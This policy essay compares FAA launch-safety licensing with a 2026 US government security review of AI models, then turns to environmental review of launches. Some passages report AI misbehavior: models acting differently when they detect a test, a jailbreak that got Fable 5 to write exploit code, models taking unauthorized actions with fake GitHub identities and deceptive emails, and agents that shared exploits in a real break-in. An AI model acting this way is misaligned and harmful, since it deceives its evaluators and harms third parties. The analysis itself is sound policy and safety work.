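On October 6, 2026, the Department of Transportation announced five proposed changes to Part 450. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial*, operators could combine three required safety analyses into one submission and skip an analysis when another approved method already addresses the same safety requirement. They would also have more flexibility to show that an alternative approach is equally safe.

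Combining the analyses should save paperwork without removing any protection if the operator still does all the work. Dropping an analysis as a duplicate is riskier, because two methods can address the same requirement and still catch different mistakes.

On November 9, the FAA made three more proposals, all about high consequence events. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that none is in force yet and that the FAA is taking comments until December 9.

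One proposed change concerns random reentries, in which a vehicle falls out of orbit naturally and the operator cannot control where it lands. Flight abort does not apply to these vehicles, and the FAA says none comes close to the required demonstrated reliability, so operators are left with the conditional casualty calculation, which can take a lot of work. Under the proposal, an operator could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to rule out a single event with several expected casualties. The FAA argues that the fragments would spread over a very large and mostly empty area, so separate pieces would be unlikely to injure several people. The ordinary limit on collective risk would still apply.

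Another proposal would let an operator switch off flight abort for one phase of flight and switch it on again for a later one. At present, the operator can stop relying on abort only if the conditions for doing so hold for the rest of the flight. The change could make sense where an abort would do little to reduce danger during one phase but would help later. Safety in the later phase would then depend on the abort system coming back on.

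The remaining proposal would clarify how to calculate expected casualties from a failure. Part 450 requires operators to set their abort limits so that certain failures cause no more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties. Some applicants calculated separate figures for flights that the safety system aborts and flights that stray without an abort, while others counted only one of these outcomes. FAA guidance did not resolve the inconsistency. The new wording would require one average that covers both outcomes.

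The choice of calculation can change whether a launch meets the limit. Suppose the safety system works 90 percent of the time, leaving 0.002 expected casualties, and fails 10 percent of the time, leaving 0.05. The average weighted by likelihood is 0.0068, which is within the limit of 0.01. A separate calculation for the cases where the system fails would give 0.05, five times the limit.

The random reentry proposal would save an applicant only an estimated 60 hours or so of engineering work, worth $5,777, and the arithmetic change would save each operator an estimated $1,347. The confusion is more instructive than these small savings, because engineers with a published number and a well-understood physical process still disagreed about how to do the calculation. An AI regulator that published a maximum score on a hacking test would likewise have to specify which tools the model could use,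 how many attempts it had and how to count a partial success.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Different kinds of evidence about AI models resemble different parts of the launch calculation. A dangerous-capability test is most like the conditional casualty figure, because it helps a reviewer judge how much harm could follow if someone got full use of the model.

A capability test measures what a model can do in a hazardous field. Evaluators might give the model difficult questions about viruses or ask it to break into a practice computer network. They might also compare how well untrained people complete a task with and without the model's help. The National Security Agency's classified test of cyber ability is one example.

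An agency can easily turn a test into a rule by prescribing the questions and a maximum score, but it is much harder to know how much danger a score represents. If a model answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, a reviewer still does not know whether it could guide someone through the laboratory work, or how many people would try. Comparing how people perform with and without the model's help measures the danger more directly, but evaluators cannot ethically ask volunteers to finish a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks.

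A low score can be more useful than a high one. If a model fails at the easy parts of a dangerous task even when skilled evaluators give it good tools and many attempts, it is unlikely to help much with the whole task. But a low score may also mean that the evaluators wrote poor instructions or gave up too soon. A user who later adds better software to the model could also get abilities that did not appear in the test.

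These tests are therefore best used to decide how much further review a model needs. The review could be short for a model that clearly lacks a dangerous ability, while the developer of a model that has one would have to show that its safeguards work. The conditional casualty limit works similarly for rockets, because an operator that exceeds it can still fly but needs another form of protection.

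Unlike a rocket part, an AI model may also be able to tell from an artificial setting or an unusual request that it is being tested. It might then behave better in a test of its conduct than it would in ordinary use, or do worse in a test of its abilities than it could. Developers have already seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare the results with records of ordinary use, or train a copy of the model on the task to see whether its score jumps. These checks can expose a misleading result, but a test that passes them may still be misleading. Part 450 requires methods to agree with past accidents and tests. A sensible equivalent for AI would require the developer to show that earlier results from the same kind of test had predicted how models behaved after release, before an agency relied on that test to judge a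 model's conduct.

### Tests of safeguards

A safeguard test measures how well a developer can keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse some requests, filters that block dangerous answers, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record how often they succeed, how long it takes, and how much skill they need.

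This is the nearest AI equivalent to testing a flight abort system. The difference is that someone who wants to misuse a model can see why one approach failed and try another, while wind and gravity do not adapt to a rocket's safety system.

A high success rate can therefore be misleading. If a filter stops 99 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure. They can also share a method that works, which lets people with much less skill use it. The rate testers measured before release might then be wrong within days.

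A regulator could still set a minimum standard. It might require that an independent team with a stated amount of time and expertise be unable to find a method that gets the model to comply with many dangerous requests. If a model failed this test, that would be a good reason to withhold approval, but a pass would show only that this team found no such method in the time it had.

Flight abort rules require a rocket operator to account for the delay between a violation of the safety limits and the abort, and for the possibility that the abort system fails. A reviewer could ask a developer that runs a model on its own servers how long it takes to notice serious misuse and cut off access, and what would happen if its monitoring failed. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copies, and they can remove many of the safeguards. Evidence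 from the hosted version would then be of little use in judging the published one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, the main claim might be that offering it through a hosted service would not significantly help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the model cannot reliably explain certain steps and that filters block help with the others. Each smaller claim would need its own evidence.

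A safety case is an explanation of why the tests, taken together, support a decision, not a measurement itself. It fits performance-based rules well because developers could use different arguments to meet the same requirement. It would also suit a layered review, in which cybersecurity experts examine the claims about hacking, biologists examine the claims about pathogens, and the lead agency checks whether the parts support the overall conclusion.

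A safety case has no natural pass mark, because the final judgment depends on whether the argument is persuasive. The developer writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence, and a well-organized document can still leave out an important danger. Schuett and colleagues assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited access to information. If they are right, an agency should not rely on a developer's safety case unless it has the power to run its own tests.

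Two features of Part 450 could reduce the danger of a one-sided argument. The rules list the sources of hazard that a flight hazard analysis must cover, which makes omissions easier to spot. They also require each operator to appoint a safety official who can independently examine the whole operation and has direct access to the person approving the flight. An AI regulator could require a similar list of dangers and a similar official.

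Operators must also record the exact version of every safety-critical system they use. A safety case for an AI model would likewise have to identify which version of the model, the filters and the instructions its evidence applied to.

### Estimates of total risk

The closest equivalent for AI models to a rocket launch's expected casualties is a quantitative risk estimate. For biological weapons, an analyst might multiply the number of people who would seriously try to make one by how much a model raises each person's chance of success and by the number of deaths a successful attack would cause.

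Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would attempt an attack each year and that each successful attack would kill 1,000 people. If the model raised each person's chance of success by 1 in 100,000, it would cause one expected death a year. If it raised the chance by 1 in 1,000, it would cause 100. Experts could reasonably disagree by this factor of 100, because successful attacks are rare and no one can safely run the experiment that would settle the question.

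A regulator could not fairly approve or reject a model based on such a number, but the estimate can still help analysts compare choices. If a safeguard would halve each person's chance of getting help, an analyst can say, without knowing the total, that it would halve this part of the risk. Making the estimate can also show which missing fact matters most.

A regulator estimating the harm from an AI model would also have to decide whether to subtract the model's expected benefits, such as helping people repair software. The FAA does not let a rocket exceed the casualty limit even if its satellite would save lives. An AI model's benefits may be as hard to estimate as its harm.

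### Beginning without an accident record

A common objection to a safety standard for AI is that regulators have too few accidents to learn from. Launch regulators have a similar problem. No licensed flight has hurt a member of the public, but that record cannot confirm that the FAA's risk estimates are accurate. If all 982 operations had run exactly at today's risk limit, the expected total would have been about 0.1 casualties, and at ten times the limit it would have been just under one.

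Less serious events provide better evidence. Rockets fail much more often than they hurt bystanders, and engineers can use those failures to check their assumptions about reliability and debris. After each flight, an operator must compare the data with its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. AI developers could learn similarly from blocked attacks, successful bypasses and minor cases of misuse. Their record would be less complete, however, because people who misuse a model have reason to hide it, which makes misuse harder to detect than a rocket failure.

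The FAA also had little data of its own when it wrote the early launch rules. It relied heavily on military and NASA ranges for safety oversight, and the National Academies' *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) notes that companies using the Air Force's main ranges had to meet Air Force standards. In 1999 the FAA adopted the Air Force's limit of 30 expected casualties from debris per million launches, according to its 2014 notice in the Federal Register.

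The FAA then considered a single, higher limit for debris, toxic releases and blast together. It decided that a higher number "would have been difficult to justify in the absence of historical data". The risk estimates were also hard to add together, because the three hazards injured people in different ways and analysts used different cautious assumptions for each. So the FAA gave each hazard its own limit of 30 per million.

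In 2010, after experience with more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, the Air Force moved to 100 per million for the three hazards combined, and NASA made a similar change. That year SpaceX needed a waiver for a mission because the combined debris risk from launch and reentry was 47 per million. The FAA granted it partly because the company would check the spacecraft's condition in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down, so the agency could treat the launch and reentry as separate events. The FAA adopted the combined limit of 100 per million in 2016. The maximum total for a launch barely rose, since three limits of 30 already allowed 90, but an operator could now exceed 30 on one hazard if the others were small.

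This history is good evidence that a regulator can set a standard without complete data. A limit is partly a decision about how much risk the public should accept, and officials can revise it as they learn more. The history is less useful for working out how to measure risk, because the FAA borrowed from organizations that had launched thousands of rockets and had working methods for estimating the danger. The agencies that test AI models have no comparable history of checking predictions against what happened after release.

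An AI regulator could still proceed in the same order as the FAA. It could start with separate, provisional requirements for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and combine them only once it had a defensible way to add the two risks.

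## The US government's security review of AI models since June 2026

The federal government has focused first on AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to create a voluntary review of the models that are best at hacking. Within four weeks, before that review existed, officials had kept the newest models of two leading companies off the general market. Together, these actions are the nearest thing to multi-agency approval for AI, although the White House denies that it approves AI models.

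### From Mythos to an executive order

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

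Trump rejected an earlier version of the order. According to Lawfare, opponents feared that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the order Trump signed allows up to 30 days.

### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to design the review together and required them to consult other officials. It assigned the most important decision to the National Security Agency (NSA).

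| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Helps design the test and the review; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| NSA, part of the Defense Department | Helps design the test and the review; its director decides which models qualify |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Helps design the test and the review; advises on which models qualify |
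| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the design and on which models qualify |
| The president's science and technology assistant | Advises on the design and on which models qualify |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce | Advises on the design |

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The agencies choose a threshold, and the NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while they are still developing the model. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see the results for its own model.

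The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts usually count the 30 days back from public release instead. The government helps choose the partners, partly to strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. Early access could let defenders repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Because these partners receive the model first, a general release could come well after the 30 days end.

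The 30 days limit how long the government can examine a model before its partners receive it. The order does not call for a decision, and it contains no procedure for a model that reviewers consider dangerous. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), a clause common in executive orders, nobody can enforce the order in court, so a company could not use it to hold the agencies to 30 days.

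The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order neither defines a covered frontier model nor provides new money. It treated the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark and Treasury as the lead for arrangements for companies to disclose their models. Neither agency has the FAA's job of gathering everyone's views and issuing one answer.

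### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

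The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood this to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit code.

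If that account is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Every safeguard in the industry has some weakness, so a regulator that withdrew a model whenever someone found a weakness would soon withdraw every model. It would need to judge how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, first by this added capability, then by how many kinds of attack the technique allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

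But nearly all the public evidence about the episode comes from Anthropic, which had lost its newest products and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Officials had a report of a hole in the safeguards of a three-day-old model, and no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Stopping first and investigating afterward was defensible because the model was hosted, so the company could restore access later. In the meantime, legitimate users lost access, including people who were using the models to find and fix flaws.

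Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with the ban, which CAISI's own department imposed.

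On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. On June 30 the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

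### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

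Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware relayed a stronger version from unnamed sources, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without the agencies' approval. The difference matters because a company can decline a request for more testing much more easily than it can ignore a warning from a cabinet secretary.

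On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and that the government responded. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer systems.

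Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "critical" level of cyber ability under OpenAI's own standard. It had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. Axios' source said the government had intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". The government had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's or had only compared the model with the one that had alarmed them in April.

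CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released the model two days later. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged to the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

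Neither case followed the executive order's division of labor. Commerce, which had only an advisory role through NIST, imposed the export controls, tested both companies' models and announced that it had approved Fable 5. White House offices that were supposed to advise on the design of a review asked OpenAI to restrict its launch. Some improvisation was unavoidable because the agencies had not finished the formal process. Even so, a company could not have told from the order which office it had to satisfy, a difficulty that the firm that launched Conestoga 1 in 1982 also faced.

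### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents. The order keeps the benchmark and its threshold secret but does not classify the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with these companies and a few others, including Meta and Nvidia.

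People briefed on those meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed-source models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials from across the administration would conduct the review as a group, with no single office in charge.

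Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes sense for a review with several participants, because they all examine almost the same version that the public will use. But a serious problem would be found shortly before launch, when the developer had little time to fix it and a delay would be most expensive.

A good argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American officials fear. It is much harder to justify secrecy about how a company applies, who reads the results, how employees may use a model under review and what happens after day 30. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026).

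Secrecy also favors the companies that officials included in the framework's preview. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, smaller developers told Nolan (2026) that customers might come to prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. New rocket companies, by contrast, can read the FAA's rules.

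The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. The order does not require the government to name the models it reviews, so the public learns of a review only when a company or an official mentions one.

OpenAI did so in September. Altman called the review of its forthcoming model Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" cyber level. Altman's praise is weak evidence of the review's quality, since he gave it before the model's release, in an interview conducted by Lutnick.

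The same month, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, which it had never done before, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. Conner's open questions included whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the American review may have prevented a second, independent set of tests, but outsiders cannot check this without the framework's text.

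### Whether the review is licensing in all but name

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the most detailed case that the review amounts to licensing. He conceded that no single step created a licensing system, but argued that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. He also argued that the export controls on Anthropic made every later request an implicit threat. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI agreed to a restriction that it openly disliked.

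Commentators with very different politics have used similar language. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. He complained that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The commentators do not all want the same remedy. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

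Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worried more that a president could use the same power secretly. In his hypothetical examples, an administration could delay a company it disliked while letting a favored rival proceed, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. With no published criteria and no list of trusted partners, such favoritism would be hard to detect.

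The administration's case rests on the order, which expressly rules out using its framework as a mandate, and on officials' statements that companies test their models and attend meetings by choice. Just Security noted that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without authority from a statute, and the order cites none. Some companies also seem to believe that they can refuse. Semafor reported concerns that firms outside the August briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the framework, a choice they would hardly have if participation were compulsory.

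The administration is technically right about the framework, because a developer would not violate the order by releasing a covered model without a review. But the export controls were binding, and nothing prevents the government from using them again. A developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" delay has to consider both. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source who said the framework relied on companies' wish to be in the government's "good graces".

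Conner went too far in saying the administration was punishing companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the ban followed a report of a jailbreak. The public evidence that the administration pressured companies is clearer than the evidence that it retaliated against them. The evidence also suggests that Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it afterward.

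A launch license binds the government as well as the operator, because it gives the operator a legal permission to show officials, insurers and courts. A developer that completes the AI review receives no comparable permission. If an official later objected to GPT-5.6, OpenAI could not cite a clearance from July, because the White House denies having given one. Developers therefore bear some of the main burdens of licensing, such as waiting and asking officials to approve their customers, without the legal security of a license.

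### Compared with the launch policy review

The FAA's policy review is the closest counterpart in launch licensing, because it also asks whether a private activity would harm national security.

| | Launch policy review | AI security review |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Yes: danger to national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations | No: the benchmark and threshold are secret, and so is the framework |
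| Deadline | Partner agencies normally get 21 days, within a legal deadline for the license | Up to 30 days of access; no deadline for a decision |
| Decision-maker | The FAA, after consulting other agencies | The NSA director decides which models qualify; no one has the formal job of deciding on release |
| Reasons | The FAA must describe problems in writing and explain a refusal | The order requires none |
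| Appeal | The applicant can reply and seek further review | The order provides none and creates no enforceable rights |

The gap in published grounds is narrower than the table suggests, because the launch rule also leaves officials a good deal of discretion by not defining "jeopardize."

The larger difference is how the government treats a company once it has a concern. Under the launch rule, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic in writing what the problem was, and Anthropic could have replied before the final decision. Instead, the company received a ban first and learned the reason informally. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the FAA examines flights that have not happened, while Commerce believed a model already in use was unsafe. An emergency may justify suspending access before the company can respond, but officials could still send written reasons within a few days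 without publishing any questions from the classified benchmark.

Speed was the one clear advantage of the informal reviews. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models 18 days after imposing them, and OpenAI moved from preview to general release in 13 days. But a cabinet secretary personally attended to both cases, and OpenAI stationed its own experts in Washington. A smaller company might not have either. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system". He said the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts for the task.

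### What a cyber test leaves out

The order covers models only on the basis of their ability to hack. The Congressional Research Service saw this as a sign of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, toward AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Conner's article cites, covers a much wider range of dangers from frontier AI, including help with chemical, biological and radiological attacks, models that escape human control, and mass job losses.

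The gap may be smaller in practice for general-purpose models, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would often be good enough at hacking to qualify, and reviewers could then test it for other dangers. Anthropic has offered the government early access to models that advance any field relevant to national security, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 filters against both biological and cyber misuse. But the order does not require tests outside cybersecurity, and it gives no named role to the health agencies or the Department of Energy. A specialized biology model with no hacking ability would not qualify.

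The benchmark also measures a model's capabilities rather than its behavior. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to the maintainers of real projects. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the results do not show how often ordinary users would see such behavior. The US government had recently scrutinized both models, but officials could not have learned from a hacking skill score that a model might attack targets outside the test.

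Some dangers arise before a model is ready for review. Nolan also described how OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents working with an unreleased model in early May. The agents were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which they later used to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A review that begins shortly before launch would come too late to prevent such an incident, although the reported limits on employees' access could reduce the danger during the review.

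The review's largest omission is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption, and Axios' sources said that the framework expressly avoids restricting such models after their release. The government has little power to make Chinese developers submit their models, and the exemption spares smaller American companies a delay. But it means the review covers the models whose release is easiest to reverse. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 soon after receiving a letter, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

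## Environmental review of launches, and whether an AI license needs one

The federal review of AI models covers only national security. A launch license also requires a study of environmental effects, though the Trump administration has proposed removing most of that study. The dispute over the proposal is relevant to whether an AI license should require an environmental review.

### Why a launch license triggers NEPA

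NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. The FAA's decision to license a private company's rocket is a federal action, so the FAA must see that the study is done first. The agency can still approve a project that it expects to do harm, provided it has examined the harm and informed the public.

Environmental review has three levels of study. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FAA applied them to space licenses.

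| Level of study | When an agency uses it | Use for space licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | A whole class of actions normally has no significant effect | None; the FAA had no exclusion for these licenses |
| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely, or the agency does not yet know | Normal for a vehicle using an existing site |
| Environmental impact statement | Significant effects would remain even after measures to reduce them | Normal for a new launch site on undeveloped land |

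If an assessment shows no significant effect, the FAA issues a "finding of no significant impact" and can go ahead. It can also reach that finding by requiring the operator to reduce an effect as a condition of approval. Otherwise, it must prepare an impact statement and publish a draft for comment. Public comment on an assessment for a space license is optional.

When GAO wrote its report, every study had to address 14 subjects, including air quality, wildlife, farmland and noise. The FAA had set thresholds of significance for only six, and officials relied on judgment for the other eight. A noise increase was significant if it was at least 1.5 decibels and affected a place, such as a residential area or school, where the daily average was already 65 decibels or would reach it. That average counted nighttime sounds as 10 decibels louder than they were. The White House Council on Environmental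 Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA rules in 2025, so the details now depend mostly on each agency's own procedures.

Under a January 2023 agreement, the Air Force normally leads the environmental study for launches from Cape Canaveral and from Vandenberg in California. The FAA takes part as a cooperating agency, then reviews the finished document and usually adopts it. The FAA leads for launches from SpaceX's own site in Texas. Its *Revised Draft Tiered Environmental Assessment for SpaceX Starship/Super Heavy Vehicle Increased Cadence* (2024) lists the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Coast Guard and NASA as cooperating agencies.

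### How wildlife, coastal and water agencies enter

NEPA only requires a study, but other environmental laws can restrict what an operator does. The FAA usually addresses those laws during the same review.

Under the Endangered Species Act, the FAA must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about land and freshwater species and the National Marine Fisheries Service about most ocean species. A single rocket program can involve a very large area. The *Biological Assessment of SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle and Reentry Operations* (2024), which the FAA sent to the fisheries service that May, covered landings in the Pacific, Indian and Atlantic Oceans.

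This duty formally requires the FAA only to consult the wildlife agency, but it often works like a requirement to get the agency's agreement. The FAA would have trouble defending in court a license that went against the agency's conclusions, so in practice it waits for them. The Coastal Zone Management Act gives coastal states a more explicit power. A state can object that a private project needing a federal license conflicts with its coastal plan, and the federal agency cannot issue the license unless the Secretary of Commerce overrides the objection.

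A company that discharges industrial wastewater into a river or wetland needs a separate permit under the Clean Water Act, usually from a state agency under federal supervision. The FAA does not control that decision, so a dispute over wastewater at the launch pad can complicate the launch license.

### What GAO found in 22 reviews

GAO examined the environmental reviews behind all 22 active licenses for launch and reentry vehicles that operated in the United States as of July 2023. It also interviewed officials and companies, including nine operators that had flown since 2018.

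Of the 22 reviews, 19 built on earlier ones. In 11 cases the FAA re-evaluated its own previous study. In four it adopted another agency's study, and in four more it re-evaluated a study it had already adopted. Only the other three licenses relied on new work, and two of those shared a single assessment.

In 2021, the FAA re-evaluated a ten-year-old environmental assessment of Pegasus, a rocket that an aircraft releases about 90 nautical miles offshore. Officials decided that 10 of the 14 environmental subjects applied. They did not re-examine farmland, because Cape Canaveral has none. In 2008, before Spaceport America in New Mexico was built, the FAA prepared an impact statement for it based on hypothetical vehicles. The agency re-evaluated that statement in 2022 to renew the license for an actual vehicle.

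In every case the FAA concluded that the overall effects were not significant or that the operator could reduce them to that level. GAO did not check whether those conclusions were accurate or whether the documents complied with NEPA. GAO also studied only licenses the FAA had granted, so it could not count projects that companies abandoned or redesigned because of a review.

Critics of NEPA can reasonably cite the results as evidence that the reviews seldom stop a launch. But some effects stayed below the threshold because of conditions from the reviews. Spaceport America, for instance, minimized its lighting to protect nearby historic sites. The findings also weaken the idea that each license requires a new study, although GAO counted types of documents and did not measure how long each took.

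### The Starship Flight 5 dispute

An old environmental study is harder to reuse when the operator changes the flight. SpaceX launches Starship, the largest rocket ever built, from Boca Chica on the Texas coast, near protected habitats. After the fourth test flight on June 6, 2024, the company planned to return the next flight's booster to the launch site and catch it with two mechanical arms on the tower.

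The FAA had assessed the program in 2022. Its *Written Re-evaluation of the 2022 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* lists what it had to reconsider for Flight 5. A ring between the booster and the upper stage would fall in a different part of the Gulf of Mexico. The returning booster's sonic boom would reach a larger area. SpaceX would also spray water from its deluge system at the launch pad during the landing, and the Coast Guard would set up safety zones.

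The FAA consulted the fisheries service about the ring and the Fish and Wildlife Service about the landing, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Starship Flight 5 Delayed To November Says Firm In Bombshell Reveal* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Texas regulators had already accused SpaceX of discharging the deluge water without the right permit.

On September 10, SpaceX complained that the FAA had pushed its estimated license date from mid-September to late November. The vehicle had been ready since the first week of August, and the company blamed "superfluous environmental analysis", as The Space Review reported. SpaceX argued that the ring's new landing point made it no more likely to hit marine life and that the sonic boom would cover only a slightly larger area.

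FAA administrator Mike Whitaker defended the delay at a House hearing on September 24. He said SpaceX had not provided a sonic boom analysis, according to FLYING's *SpaceX Starship Launch Delay ‘Necessary,’ FAA Administrator Tells Congress*. He also said the company had applied without disclosing that it was violating Texas and federal law, as MyRGV's *FAA cites safety concerns in delaying SpaceX Boca Chica launch* reported. Whitaker called the sonic boom analysis a safety matter. SpaceX replied in a letter to Representative Kevin Kiley that the booms raised only environmental questions and that earlier reviews had settled them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2024).

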